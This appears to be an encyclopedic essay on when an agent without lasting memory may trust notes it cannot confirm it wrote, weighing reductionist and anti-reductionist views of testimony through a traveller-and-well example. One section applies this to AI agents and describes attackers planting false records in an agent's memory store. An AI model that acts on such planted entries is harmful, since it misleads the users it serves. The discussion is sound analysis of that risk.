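# When an agent without lasting memory should trust notes it cannot confirm it wrote

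## Notes that their reader cannot remember writing

A resetting agent keeps its general knowledge and skills from one episode to the next but loses all memory of particular events. It may be a person with severe amnesia, a character in a thought experiment or an AI system. The agent can carry what it learns into the next episode only by writing it down in a store, such as a notebook, file or database. An entry is a single note in the store, read as a claim that something is true. Other people can often write in the store too. Because the agent cannot remember writing even its own entries, it has to decide what to believe without recalling who wrote each one.

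Philosophers have addressed parts of this problem in debates about testimony, memory and self-trust, which yield four positions. The first requires evidence that an entry's source is reliable. The second permits the agent to believe an entry by default unless it has reason for doubt. The third gives the agent special reason to trust its own notes. The fourth treats the agent's past self as a witness to be judged like any other.

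### The traveller and the well

Suppose a traveller loses all memory of events each night. In the morning she still speaks her language, knows that foul water makes people ill and can use the testing kit in her bag. She is staying in a guesthouse where anyone can pick up her notebook. She opens it and reads, "I tested well 3. The water is safe."

Memory can fail in this selective way because it consists of several systems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* distinguishes memory for skills, for facts and for events one has lived through. You may remember that Plato taught Aristotle, but you cannot remember Plato teaching him, since you were not there. The traveller keeps her skills and general facts but loses the events. The example must also assume that she loses the particular facts she learned yesterday. Otherwise she might wake up knowing that well 3 is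 safe, with no idea how she knew it, and would not need the notebook.

She faces two questions, whether she wrote the entry and whether it is true. Writing in the first person makes them easy to confuse. Whether "I tested well 3" is true depends on who wrote it. If the guesthouse keeper tested the well and wrote the entry, it is true of him but not of her. "The water is safe" means the same whoever wrote it, and this is the part she needs. The answers to the two questions can combine in four ways.

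| | The water is safe | The water is not safe |
|---|---|---|
| She wrote the entry and nobody has altered it | She tested the well properly and recorded the result. | She misread the test, or the well has gone bad since. |
| Someone else wrote or altered the entry | Another guest tested the well and left her a true note. | Somebody made a mistake, or wants her to drink bad water. |

The top row holds the authentic entries, which the agent wrote itself and nobody has altered since. Whether an entry is authentic does not determine whether it is true, as the diary of Clive Wearing shows. Wearing is an English musician who lost his memory to encephalitis. His wife Deborah told Radiolab (2010) that she and others wrote the first entries, which correctly named the hospital he was in. Then he began to write his own, which were false. At 10:06 he recorded that he was awake for the first time, and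 at 10:07 he recorded the same thing and added that the last entry should be ignored. According to The Isis (2012), a student magazine, Wearing recognised the handwriting as his but rejected the earlier entries, insisting that he had been unconscious when he wrote them.

Authorship still matters to the traveller because it is evidence about whether the entry is true, though it doesn't settle the question. If she wrote the entry, its author knew how to test a well and presumably had no wish to poison her. If someone else wrote it, she may know nothing about that person's skill or motives. The question here is only what she may believe. Whether she should drink is a separate question, which depends on how thirsty she is, how far away the next well is and how ill the water could make her.

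### Confirmed, unconfirmed and suspect entries

An entry's provenance is who wrote it, from what source, and what has happened to it since. Provenance is confirmed when the traveller has good grounds for thinking that she wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it, for example when she finds the notebook in a strongbox under an unbroken seal that she knows how to check. It is unconfirmed when she lacks such grounds but sees no sign of tampering, as when the notebook was lying on the common table and the page looks ordinary. It is suspect when she has some evidence that someone else wrote or changed the entry, for example when the paper under the "3" looks scraped or another guest warns her that people have been writing in her book.

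These states describe the traveller's evidence, which may not match what happened. A careful forger leaves an entry that is merely unconfirmed. If the traveller scrapes out a digit to correct her own mistake, the entry will look suspect to her the next day, even though she wrote all of it.

Unconfirmed entries are the hard case, and so is deciding when one becomes suspect. An entry becomes suspect when the agent encounters a defeater, a consideration that removes or weakens the right to believe something. *Epistemic Defeaters* gives the example of believing that the bowl on the table holds sugar until you drink the coffee and it tastes of salt. The salty taste is direct evidence against the belief. Other defeaters leave open whether the belief is true but count against its source. In *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, Christoph Kelp discusses someone who sees a surface that looks red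 and then learns that a red light is shining on it. The surface may well be red, but the person can no longer tell by looking at it.

The scraped paper resembles the red light. It takes away the traveller's reason for thinking that well 3 is good, but it does not show that the water is foul, since the alteration may have been innocent. If three guests fell ill after drinking from well 3, that would count directly against the entry, even if she had found the notebook in the strongbox.

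The border is less sharp than these examples make it look. If the mere fact that other people could have written in the notebook were a defeater, every entry outside the strongbox would be suspect, and the middle category would be empty. A defeater seems to require something besides opportunity, such as a motive or a known rate of tampering. Suppose the keeper tells the traveller that guests altered half the notebooks left on that table last year. She then has a serious reason to doubt her own entry, even though the page shows no sign of tampering. If the keeper's figure were one in ten thousand, she would more likely be reassured. An unconfirmed entry becomes suspect somewhere between those two rates, and there seems to be no reason to expect an exact threshold.

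Facts that the traveller is unaware of give her no reason to doubt an entry, but they may prevent her from knowing what it states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes Henry, who drives through a town full of papier-mâché barns, knows nothing about them, and happens to look at one of the few real ones. He reasonably and correctly believes that he sees a barn, but his being right seems too much a matter of luck to count as knowledge. The traveller would be in Henry's place if a prankster had altered every notebook in the guesthouse except hers. Her entry would still be unconfirmed and not suspect, because she would have no reason to doubt it. She might reasonably believe that the water is safe, but she might not know it.

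### Taking someone's word

In philosophy, testimony is what a speaker or writer says, taken as a reason to believe it. If a colleague mentions that the train is late and you believe her because she said so, you are relying on testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* applies the word whenever one person tells another something.

A note by an unknown writer, perhaps meant only for its author, is less obviously testimony. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, distinguishes testimony on the speaker's side, which requires an intention to convey information, from testimony on the hearer's side, which requires only that the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying it. The traveller can therefore treat the entry as testimony on the hearer's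 side without knowing who wrote it.

Reductionism is the view that believing testimony needs support from other sources, such as observation and inference. For example, you might believe a friend who says your team won last night because you know that she is a sports reporter and highly reliable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the hearer must have positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. Anti-reductionism, also called non-reductionism, is the view that a hearer may believe testimony without such support unless there is reason to doubt it. If you ask a passer-by in a foreign city where your hotel is and she says it is three blocks down the road, anti-reductionists hold that you may believe her even though you know nothing about her.

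The disagreement goes back to the eighteenth century. David Hume thought that our confidence in witnesses comes from observing how often they turn out to be right. Thomas Reid replied that if trust came from experience, children would trust least when they had the least experience, but that is when they trust most readily.

Both camps add the condition that the hearer must have no undefeated defeater, meaning no unanswered reason for doubt. Neither a reductionist nor an anti-reductionist would therefore let the traveller believe a suspect entry until she had resolved the doubt raised by the scraped paper. They disagree less than one might expect about a confirmed entry, since she will usually have some general knowledge of her own competence to offer as a positive reason. They give her different advice about an unconfirmed entry.

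Anti-reductionists often argue for a default entitlement, a right to believe something without first having evidence that its source is reliable. For example, you believe that you ate breakfast this morning. You haven't checked that your memory is reliable, and would struggle to do so without relying on it, but it would be odd to say that you have no right to the belief. Martin Smith, in *Full Blooded Entitlement*, describes entitlement as a justification that nobody has to earn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares it to the right to vote, which an adult citizen has without working for it or even knowing about it. Unlike the right to vote, this entitlement is lost as soon as the believer has good reason for doubt.

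The philosopher Tyler Burge lists both memory and the word of others among the things we may rely on in this way. The traveller could therefore argue for a default entitlement by comparing the entry either to a memory or to something a person has told her.

### Between memory and testimony

Like a memory, a note to oneself carries what an agent found out earlier to the same agent later, and it cannot improve on the original finding. If the agent bungled a test, writing down the result and reading it later will not correct the mistake. Philosophers long described memory as a storehouse that keeps what people put into it, while psychologists now hold that remembering selects, expands and recombines what it draws on. A notebook fits the storehouse description better than memory does, because its words stay the same unless someone tampers with them.

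The traveller's notes resemble testimony because she has to form a new belief from them, whereas a remembered belief ordinarily just persists. She wakes up with no belief about well 3 and acquires one by reading a sentence, working out what it means and accepting it, much as she would if a stranger had handed her the page. Written notes also expose her to a kind of deception that private memory largely escapes, because someone could add a line to them overnight. People can distort one another's memories by suggestion, but they cannot edit them that directly.

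According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Green argues that memory and testimony can each be redescribed as the other. If you treat your earlier self as a different person, and remembering as reading that person's message, memory becomes testimony. If you treat a speaker as your agent, so that her actions count as yours, testimony becomes memory. Green claims that neither change affects what makes the resulting belief a good one. A critic can answer that relying on your own earlier efforts is different in kind from relying on someone else's.

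For most people the first redescription is a fiction, but for the traveller half of it is literally true, because she does read a message. It is still an open question whether the woman who wrote it yesterday should count, for this purpose, as someone else. Philosophers have used other examples of notebooks to argue the point in opposite directions. David James Barnett describes a detective with a diary, while Otto, an invented man with Alzheimer's disease, relies on his notebook so heavily that some count it as part of his mind.

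### People and AI systems in the traveller's position

Nobody matches the traveller exactly, but some patients come close. Squire and Wixted (2011) describe H.M., who could form no new memories after an operation for epilepsy but showed no general intellectual loss. The closest case appears to be a woman known as FL. *Losing memories overnight* (Smith, Frascino and colleagues, 2010) records her account that since a car accident in 2005 her memory has been normal during the day, but she forgets each day's events during a night's sleep. According to *The Psychologist*, an hour's nap did not harm her memory, and she avoided the overnight loss by setting an alarm to wake her after three and a half hours.

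Severe amnesia usually removes more memory than the thought experiment assumes. In *Subjective experience of 'Stream of Consciousness Impairment' in three patients*, Servais, Gérard and colleagues (2026) describe three people in Toulouse who kept their language but had also lost much of their past. One could not give his own address or the ages of his sons. Like Wearing, all three sometimes felt that they had only just become conscious. A reader in that condition may have trouble with an entry for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. Even so, Oliver Sacks points out in *The Abyss* (2007) that finding diary entries in their own handwriting is one of the few ways amnesiacs can infer their amnesia.

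AI agents fit the definition more closely. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's AI assistants, gets its general knowledge and skills from training and, in its basic form, carries nothing over from one use to the next. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, reserves the word "agent" for systems that add a memory that persists across interactions. An agent that starts each session afresh and reads its stored notes does what the traveller does every morning.

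Others may also be able to write in the agent's notebook. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that keep records between sessions, mentions customer-support agents whose cases pass through many operators, and groups of agents that share one workspace. An attacker can plant a false record during an ordinary exchange, and the record may take effect long after the attacker has left. Ding and colleagues want each stored item to carry its provenance, which they define as the source, timestamp and transformation that produced it, but they find that agents rarely re-examine where a record came from. Many of the items they survey are permissions, preferences or commitments, which raise questions of authority as well as truth. The entry about well 3 is a simpler kind of record that serves only as evidence, so its reader only has to decide whether to believe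 it.

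## The view that trust must rest on evidence about the source

A reductionist would say the traveller should believe the entry about well 3 only if she has evidence that its writer was likely to be right. This view is attractive because anyone who believes every note she comes across is easy to mislead. But most of the evidence she could gather about her own notebook disappears overnight with her other memories.

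### Experience and gullibility

In *Of Miracles*, Hume argued that we can infer one thing from another only because we have found the two together before, as with smoke and fire. He applied this rule to testimony as well, since nothing in a report by itself connects it to the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the resulting inference into steps: someone is telling me that something is so; this person, or people like her, have generally been reliable about such things; so she is probably reliable now; so it is true.

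This explains why we trust some reports more than others. Hume says we are suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence. He wanted belief to follow the balance of experience, so that a hundred cases against fifty leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one make us fairly sure. He also thought trust is reasonable only because people remember tolerably well, tend to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught lying. The traveller therefore has reasons both to trust her notes and to doubt them. A test recorded on the day it was done relies little on memory. But shame restrains people only if they might be caught, and someone who altered her notes would run little risk of that, because she doesn't remember writing them.

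The best-known modern defence of the view comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker. In *Against Gullibility* (1994), she attacks the idea that a hearer may presume any speaker trustworthy without evidence, which she calls "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She argues that lies and honest mistakes are common, at least on some subjects, so you should not conclude that a statement is true merely because somebody made it, just as you should not conclude that a mushroom is edible merely because it grew in a wood where many are poisonous.

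One of Jennifer Lackey's examples is close to the traveller's case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, you see some aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt the report, but no reason to accept it either, and believing it seems irrational. You don't know whether the aliens keep honest diaries, or even whether the marks mean what they would mean in English. Some anti-reductionists don't share the intuition that believing the report would be irrational. A reductionist can add that the traveller is better off than the aliens' reader because she knows a good deal about human beings and why they keep notebooks, and that this knowledge is what might justify her in believing an entry.

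Paul Faulkner, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also argues that testimony needs more support than perception because people, unlike landscapes, can lie. Green, who compared memory with testimony, replies that people can also fake objects. This reply has some force in the guesthouse case, because a person who could alter the traveller's notebook could also have tampered with her testing kit. If the mere possibility of deceit meant she needed evidence before trusting her notes, she would also need it before trusting the kit. A better argument for reductionism would appeal to how often people actually write false things.

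### Testimony in general and this entry in particular

Global reductionism requires evidence that testimony in general is reliable. The traveller would reason that since people's claims are generally true, and somebody has claimed that the water in well 3 is safe, it probably is. Local reductionism requires evidence that this source is reliable on this occasion, so she would need grounds for thinking that whoever wrote the entry was right about this well.

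The global version has serious difficulties, most of which the philosopher C. A. J. Coady raised against Hume. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, sets them out and largely accepts the first, which is that Hume's argument uses testimony to show that testimony is reliable. Hume appeals to what "we" have observed, but each of us has observed very little and knows what other people have observed because they told us. When Hume remarks that nobody in any age or country has seen a dead man come back to life, he is relying on a great many reports.

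Coady's other complaint is that if he gave up those reports and kept only the cases he had checked himself, he would have far too few. Nobody has personally confirmed more than a tiny fraction of what they accept about history, medicine or geography. Even direct observation depends on other people's word, as in Lipton's example of the labels on a scientist's chemicals. The traveller's testing kit has the same weakness, because she can see what colour the strip turns but needs a chart printed by somebody else to know what the colour means.

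Lipton considers whether evidence about people you have checked could justify trusting people you haven't. You confirm that your acquaintances are reliable, then trust their judgement about people you will never meet, and so on. He concludes that a few direct checks are far too little evidence to support so much trust.

A figure for how reliable testimony is in general would also be of limited use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that your friends are probably very reliable about the music they like and perhaps much less so about politics. Coady argued that a language in which every report was false would be impossible, since nobody could learn it or work out what the reports meant. Even if he is right, this doesn't help the traveller, because, as Fricker observes, such an argument doesn't limit how often any single speaker lies. Nor does it limit how much of a single notebook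 is false.

Fricker agrees that the global project is hopeless, because children acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting adults, but she denies that anyone needs to complete it. Knowing that most testimony is true would not be enough to justify believing a particular statement, since the circumstances may make that statement doubtful. It is also unnecessary, because you can know that a notoriously inaccurate person is right about what she had for breakfast. The hearer needs evidence about the particular speaker and statement that doesn't depend on the speaker's own word.

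Lipton compares the local project to a trial. A court can assess two witnesses without assuming that anything either of them has said is true, while relying freely on what it has learned from other people. The traveller can treat the notebook as the witness and assess it using everything she learned at school, although most of that came from teachers and books, so long as she doesn't rely on the notebook itself.

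Reductionists differ over how far this permission extends. The strict condition given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rules out reasons based on any testimony. *The Epistemology of Testimony* (Pritchard 2004), which counts a written note as testimony, describes a looser version that requires only that the reasons be independent of the testimony in question. If the guesthouse keeper assures the traveller that nobody has touched her notebook, his assurance can count as a reason only on the looser version. But Pritchard warns that the assurance will itself need support, perhaps from another guest, whose word will also need support. If the traveller's only ground for trusting the keeper is an entry in the notebook describing him as honest, her reasoning is circular, because it relies on the notebook she is trying to check.

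### What the traveller has besides the notebook

On the local version, everything depends on what the traveller can find out without assuming that her notes are true.

| What she has | What it might tell her about the entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Present observation | The page looks ordinary, and there is a used test strip in her bag. | Which well the strip came from |
| General knowledge | People seldom want to poison strangers, and guesthouses usually have drinkable water. | Whether this writer was an exception |
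| Reasoning | The entry fits what she has seen this morning. | Whether a careful forger made it fit |
| Checks she can finish today | Other entries turn out to be right, or well 3 itself passes a test. | Anything too distant, too slow or already past |

Fricker holds that the traveller needs to know the writer was both sincere and competent, meaning that if she sincerely asserted that the water was safe, it would be. Fricker lets a hearer assume that a speaker is sincere while staying alert for signs of the opposite. A hearer may also assume competence on everyday matters about which people are nearly always right, such as their own names, where they work, or whether they "had eggs this morning". Testing a well is not one of these matters, so to accept the entry about well 3 the traveller needs to know something about the writer's skill.

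According to Fricker, hearers are entitled to make these assumptions only in a community where people tend to be sincere and to get everyday things right. So if guests had altered half the notebooks left on the common table, the traveller could not rely on people's general honesty.

Staying alert is also harder with a page than with a person. Fricker thinks that insincerity often shows in a speaker's voice and manner, and a notebook has neither. Alertness may not work well even face to face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from social psychology that people are poor at telling when someone is saying something false, though other researchers dispute this. If the objection is right, noticing nothing wrong is weak evidence in a conversation and weaker still when the traveller is reading a note.

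Jonathan Adler, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on testimony, credits hearers with more background evidence. Lying is usually more trouble than honesty, a stranger giving directions rarely gains anything by misleading you, and people who deceive others risk their reputations. We also filter out wildly implausible claims without trying. Every competent adult already knows all this, so a hearer can have good evidence for believing a stranger without making any special check.

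The traveller keeps this kind of evidence because it is general knowledge. She has forgotten the conversations that taught it to her, but most adults have forgotten nearly all of theirs too. It gives her good reason to think that whoever first wrote about well 3 meant no harm. It is weaker evidence about whether someone changed the number afterwards, and a person who anonymously alters a private notebook puts little of their reputation at risk.

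Fricker thinks a hearer does better to explain why a speaker said something than to count how often the speaker has been right. Bertrand Russell imagined a chicken that expects food from the man who has always fed it, on the day he comes to wring its neck. Fricker remarks that the chicken would have been less surprised if it had tried to understand why he fed it. Lipton develops the same idea as inference to the best explanation, in which we believe what someone tells us when its truth is part of the best explanation of the facts, including the fact that they said it.

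This is the most promising method for the traveller because it lets her use facts unrelated to past entries. Suppose her bag contains a used test strip showing the colour for clean water, and the mud on her boots matches the path to well 3. If she tested the well and wrote down the result, that explains the strip, the mud and the entry together. If another guest wrote the entry as a joke, the strip and the mud need another explanation; the guest might have planted them, but that would take a lot of work for a joke.

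### The record kept in the notebook

Most people judge a source mainly by its record. If a friend has been right about twenty restaurants, you trust her about the twenty-first. Fricker accepts such a record as evidence, provided that you can establish it without relying on your friend's own testimony. Normally you can, because you ate at the restaurants and remember that they were good.

Suppose the traveller, who doesn't remember checking any entries, finds a tally at the back of the notebook: "Entries checked so far, 40. Correct, 39." She knows about the 39 successes only from the notebook, and the tally is itself an entry she can't confirm she wrote. A reductionist would accept a track record like this as evidence that the entry about well 3 is probably right, but to use it she must already trust the tally without independent support. A forger who could change "well 2" to "well 3" could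 also have written the tally.

A longer record does not help. She might find a separate page for each check, with dates and details, and a note on how carefully she did them, but she would still need evidence about the source of each page, just as she did for the first.

This is Coady's circle on a smaller scale, so a defence of the larger circle might also apply here. Adler doubts that the larger circle is fatal. We know about the past success of our senses partly through our senses. He suggests that if we may never use past testimony to judge testimony, we may also have to stop using that past success to judge perception, which most of us would be unwilling to do.

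The defence seems much weaker for the notebook. When people check testimony against other testimony, they draw on many speakers who have different interests and often contradict one another, so the check can expose unreliable testimony. If half of your acquaintances were liars, their stories would soon conflict. But anyone able to change the notebook's entries could also change the traveller's tally, so it could easily read "39 out of 40" whether or not someone had tampered with the book. The tally therefore gives little support for trusting the notes.

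The notebook's entries are weak evidence about each other. A careless forger might change the number on one page and overlook another page that reads, "Well 3 is still closed for repairs." If a hundred entries written over many weeks agree in small details, that is some evidence against clumsy tampering, but much weaker evidence against tampering by someone who has read the whole notebook.

Local reductionism was meant to avoid the difficulties of the global version by requiring evidence about only the source in question. This often works for an ordinary hearer, who can remember the source being right. The traveller has an adult's knowledge of the world, but each morning she remembers no more about her own notebook than about one she has just found in the street, so she has to start again with whatever she can observe that day.

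### Checking a few entries

She can observe quite a lot in a day. If the notebook says that the bakery is opposite the church, that the third stair creaks and that the blue jug has a crack in it, she can go and check. What she observes doesn't depend on the notebook being right, and she needs to remember it only until she goes to sleep. Spot checks therefore avoid the circularity, but only for that day.

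Suppose the notebook has 100 entries, and she picks 20 at random and finds them all correct. If 20 of the 100 were false, she would get this result only about once in 150 attempts. If 10 were false, she would get it about once in 10. If only one were false, she would miss it four times out of five. Her check is therefore good evidence that the notebook is not full of errors, but poor evidence that nobody has changed one particular line. To work out how confident she should be, she would also need some idea of how common tampering is.

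The calculation assumes that she could have checked any entry she drew, but in practice she can't. One entry records that she borrowed ten coins from the keeper last week, which she can no longer observe, and another describes a town that may be three days' walk away. Suppose she can check only 60 of the 100 entries in a day, and she draws her sample of 20 from those. The sample is evidence about the rest of the 60. To extend the result to the other 40, she needs a reason to think that errors are equally common in both groups. Even honest errors may be more common among the 40, because entries that are hard to check today were perhaps hard to get right in the first place.

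A deliberate forger who understands the traveller's situation will leave the bakery and the blue jug alone and change an entry she cannot check. He may also add a few true, easily checked entries to improve the notebook's record. She will then find 20 correct entries out of 20, just as she would if he had never touched the notebook, so the result gives her no reason to think it is untouched.

Writing about a different subject, Lipton describes someone who can open only one oyster, finds a pearl in it, and infers that all the others contain pearls. The traveller's position is similar but worse in one respect, because somebody may have chosen which oysters she could open.

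Coady raised a related difficulty for Hume. Any report belongs to many classes at once, and it isn't obvious which class's track record should be used to judge it. The entry about well 3 could be classed with entries about water, entries in black ink, entries near the front of the book or entries that somebody might profit from changing. Lipton answers that all reasoning from experience faces this problem, and that we manage to reason from experience anyway. His answer seems fair for ordinary cases, but it is less reassuring when someone else is using knowledge of the reader's methods to choose which entries to change.

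The traveller can still make her checks harder to evade. A forger has to guess which entries she will examine, so a check he thought she would never make is better evidence than several easy ones. She might walk a whole day to test the most distant well in the book. She can also ask, as Fricker's approach suggests, who would gain from a false entry and which entry they would falsify. If the keeper sells water from well 3, the traveller should look at the entries for the other wells.

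She learns more from an entry that fails a check than from one that passes. If she finds a line that someone has clearly altered, she learns that a person with access to the book was willing to change it, which gives her reason to doubt the entries she cannot check. A correct entry about a creaking stair does not give her equally strong reason to trust them. An innocent mistake, such as a misspelt street name, would matter much less than an alteration.

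The traveller could also test well 3. If the water passes, she no longer needs the entry. Fricker distinguishes between what a hearer learns from a speaker and what she already knows independently, and on this account the traveller's belief that the water is safe would rest on the test. If the entry proved correct, she would have slightly more reason to trust the notebook for the rest of the day.

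Slow tests don't help her in this way, because a check that lasts longer than an episode ends up depending on the store. Suppose a test for bacteria takes two days. She can fill a jar, label it "Well 3" and leave it on the windowsill, and on the second morning she will find the jar and read the label. But the label is another entry she doesn't remember writing, and someone could have moved it from one jar to another.

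### When no check is possible

Sometimes the traveller will have no strip in her bag, no time to sample the notebook and no way to test the well. Fricker does not claim that a hearer can always find evidence for trusting a speaker, and a reductionist would advise a hearer who has none to withhold belief, which is different from believing that the water is unsafe. Hume's rule that belief should follow the strength of the evidence might allow her slight confidence if her general knowledge of people counts as evidence, but not enough to treat the matter as settled.

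The traveller can use an entry without believing it. She might test well 3 before the others when she next has the chance, or boil its water before drinking it. Fricker adds that we are less ready to accept what someone says without checking it when a lot depends on it, which suggests that the traveller should be stricter about entries on drinking water than about entries on the blue jug.

This caution is a burden even if the keeper, the guests and the traveller are all honest. Adler observes that people usually have no practical way of checking a speaker's reliability or sincerity, and he argues that Fricker's demand for alertness faces a dilemma. If being alert takes no special effort, her view barely differs from one that permits trust by default. If it does take effort, people can't keep it up. The effort is greater for the traveller, since she can carry the result of a check into the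 next day only by writing it down.

Critics regard a consequence like this as a reason to look for a more permissive rule, such as Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, which lets a person believe what she is told unless she has stronger reasons not to. But as Pritchard points out, leading to scepticism is hardly an objection to a view, because the scepticism may be warranted. The traveller's need for information does not make her notes more likely to be true. If she believed them without evidence, anyone who forged a note could direct her plans for weeks.

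Her plans would still be very short. Suppose there are twelve wells around the guesthouse and testing one takes her most of a day. Someone with an ordinary memory could test all twelve in under two weeks and then decide where to settle or which well to repair. The traveller can also test a different well each day and write down every result, but on the thirteenth morning she has twelve entries and, if nothing outside the notebook supports them, no right to believe any of them. Testing the first well again to check its entry would take most of another day, and by the next morning she would have only another note about it.

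## The view that notes may be believed by default

After twelve days of testing, the traveller has an entry for each well and no independent evidence that any entry is true. An anti-reductionist would let her believe all twelve, as long as she has no reason to doubt them. Fricker would see this as gullibility. A defender of the view has to explain why someone has a right to believe a sentence when she knows nothing about the person who wrote it.

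### Trust before evidence

Reid called our readiness to believe what people tell us the principle of credulity, and he thought nature had matched it with a readiness to tell the truth. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, quotes Reid's argument that if we started out no more inclined to believe than to disbelieve, we would have to examine every statement before accepting it, and most people could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what they hear. Reid concludes that nature inclines us to believe a statement when nothing counts against it.

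Critics usually grant that children may trust people before they can assess them, but reply that adults know a good deal about when people tell the truth. Yet each morning the traveller knows as little about her notebook as a child on the first day of school knows about her teacher. If the child may believe the teacher, it isn't obvious why the traveller may not believe the notebook. A reductionist could say that we merely excuse the child because she can't do any better, whereas the traveller can suspend judgement. But an excuse doesn't turn a belief into knowledge, and we usually say that the child knows what the teacher taught her.

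Reid mostly describes human nature. Coady tried to show that trust also has a rational basis by considering what it takes to understand other people. A visitor learning an unknown language, for example, might work out the word for "well" by noticing that people use it when a well is nearby. If their reports had no connection with their surroundings, she could not begin to learn the language, and she would have no grounds for calling the sounds reports. So if she can understand a community's reports, a fair number of them must be true. As Fricker observed, any single speaker could still lie, but the argument gives anti-reductionists a reason for general trust that doesn't depend on counting how often people have been right.

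### Burge's Acceptance Principle

Burge stated the view most exactly in 1993. Under his Acceptance Principle, which Simion and Kelp (2020) quote in *How to Be an Anti-Reductionist*, a person has the right to believe any claim presented as true that he can understand, "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so".

People present something as true when they assert, report or confirm it, but not when they guess or suggest it. The entry "Perhaps try well 3" would give the traveller no right to believe that the water is safe. She also has to understand the entry, so she could not accept a line written in a code she has forgotten. A faint doubt would not remove her right to believe an entry, because the reasons against believing it must be stronger than that.

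Burge meant the principle as a starting point. He wondered, admitting some exaggeration, whether it could ever be enough to settle what to believe for anyone over eleven, since older people nearly always know something for or against what they hear. The traveller may be one of the few adults for whom the principle provides much of the justification for believing what they are told.

This right is what Burge calls an entitlement, as opposed to a justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that a justification consists of reasons, while an entitlement does not, and that a person need not be able to state or even understand her entitlement to have it. A three-year-old who sees a dog on the lawn is entitled to believe that it is there, although she could not say whether eyesight is reliable. A belief can have both kinds of support. If the traveller finds a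 used test strip that matches the entry, she gains a justification and keeps her entitlement.

An entitlement has conditions, though the believer needn't know about them. According to Graham, Burge requires that the person's way of forming beliefs be working properly and be reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which people acquired it. So believing what people write must be a reliable way of finding things out, though the traveller doesn't have to show that it is.

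On this view, a hearer can be entitled to believe a lie, much as she can be entitled to believe what she sees when it is an illusion. She also keeps the entitlement if conditions stop being normal without her noticing, which is why the traveller could reasonably believe her entry in the case of the prankster.

### From making sense to being true

Burge argues that a statement deserves belief by default if it is intelligible. Graham reconstructs the argument in two steps: an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is a sign of truth. An intelligible statement is therefore a sign of truth.

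Whoever wrote "I tested well 3. The water is safe" must have had the ideas of a well, a test and safety, and been able to form beliefs and act on them. Damp on the page could produce such a sentence only by a fluke. A being who forms beliefs and acts on reasons relies on perception, memory and inference, which mostly lead to true beliefs in normal conditions, so the writer probably had many true beliefs, including some about wells. Both conclusions hold only in the absence of contrary evidence.

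Rational people lie when it suits them, which is a difficulty for this view. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar may be acting sensibly, but one function of his reason is then working against another. Burge thinks a hearer may presume there is no such conflict unless the hearer has a special reason to suspect one.

Graham raises three doubts about this. First, a thing can have a function and still fail at it most of the time. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, but hardly any do, and a rabbit's alarm system may keep rabbits alive even if most of the alarms are false. Second, much of what people tell us comes from their senses, and Burge himself came to think that perception isn't inherently reliable. The third doubt seems the most serious. Reason may have the function of giving me true beliefs without having the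 function of giving them to you. Telling someone something is an action, and people weigh actions by what they want to achieve. Someone who lies to prevent a great harm need not be failing at reasoning in the way that someone who believes against the evidence is.

The last doubt would matter less if the traveller knew she had written the entry for her own use, but she can't confirm that. Graham still accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason. He thinks people's honesty has more to do with how they live together. If the entitlement came from reason alone, it would cover any intelligible writer, but if it comes from human social life, it may depend on whether the writer is in the kind of situation that keeps people honest.

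### An entry with no known author

On Burge's version, a reader is entitled to believe a note by default without knowing who wrote it. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that the principle covers everyone who presents something as true. Knowing who wrote a note is still useful, because it may give the reader more reason to believe the note or a reason to doubt it.

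Burge's argument applies to any rational source, human or not. In Lackey's case of the aliens' notebook, his principle therefore implies that the reader may believe the report about the tigers if she seems to understand it and has no reason to doubt it. This answer is unpopular, and anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to reject the principle, or at least to restrict it to people.

The principle also covers some entries that nobody asserted. Suppose the traveller wrote "The water is unsafe" and a spilt drink washed out the "un". Graham words the principle so that it protects a reader who takes something for an assertion, even if she is mistaken, so she may believe that the water is safe. She would not know it even if it happened to be true, because on Burge's account what a reader knows from a message depends on how well supported it was at its source.

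Ignorance of the author causes more trouble when it affects what the entry means. Burge distinguishes words that any speaker of the language can understand from names and words such as "I" and "that", which require knowledge of the occasion. Unless the traveller knows who wrote "I tested well 3", she doesn't know who did the testing. She also can't be sure whether the writer numbered the wells as she does or, if the entry has no date, when the water was safe. She may believe that somebody tested a well they called number 3 and found the water safe at the time, but before drinking she wants to know whether the water is safe today.

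This view oddly protects anonymous writers. The traveller would have to doubt the entry if she knew it came from a guest who tells lies for fun, but she may believe it if she doesn't know who wrote it, so the guest does better by not signing. Burge could reply that this is true of all evidence, and that a person can respond only to the doubts she has. That reply is fair, but it makes the right to believe an anonymous note look easy to exploit.

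### Norms of telling

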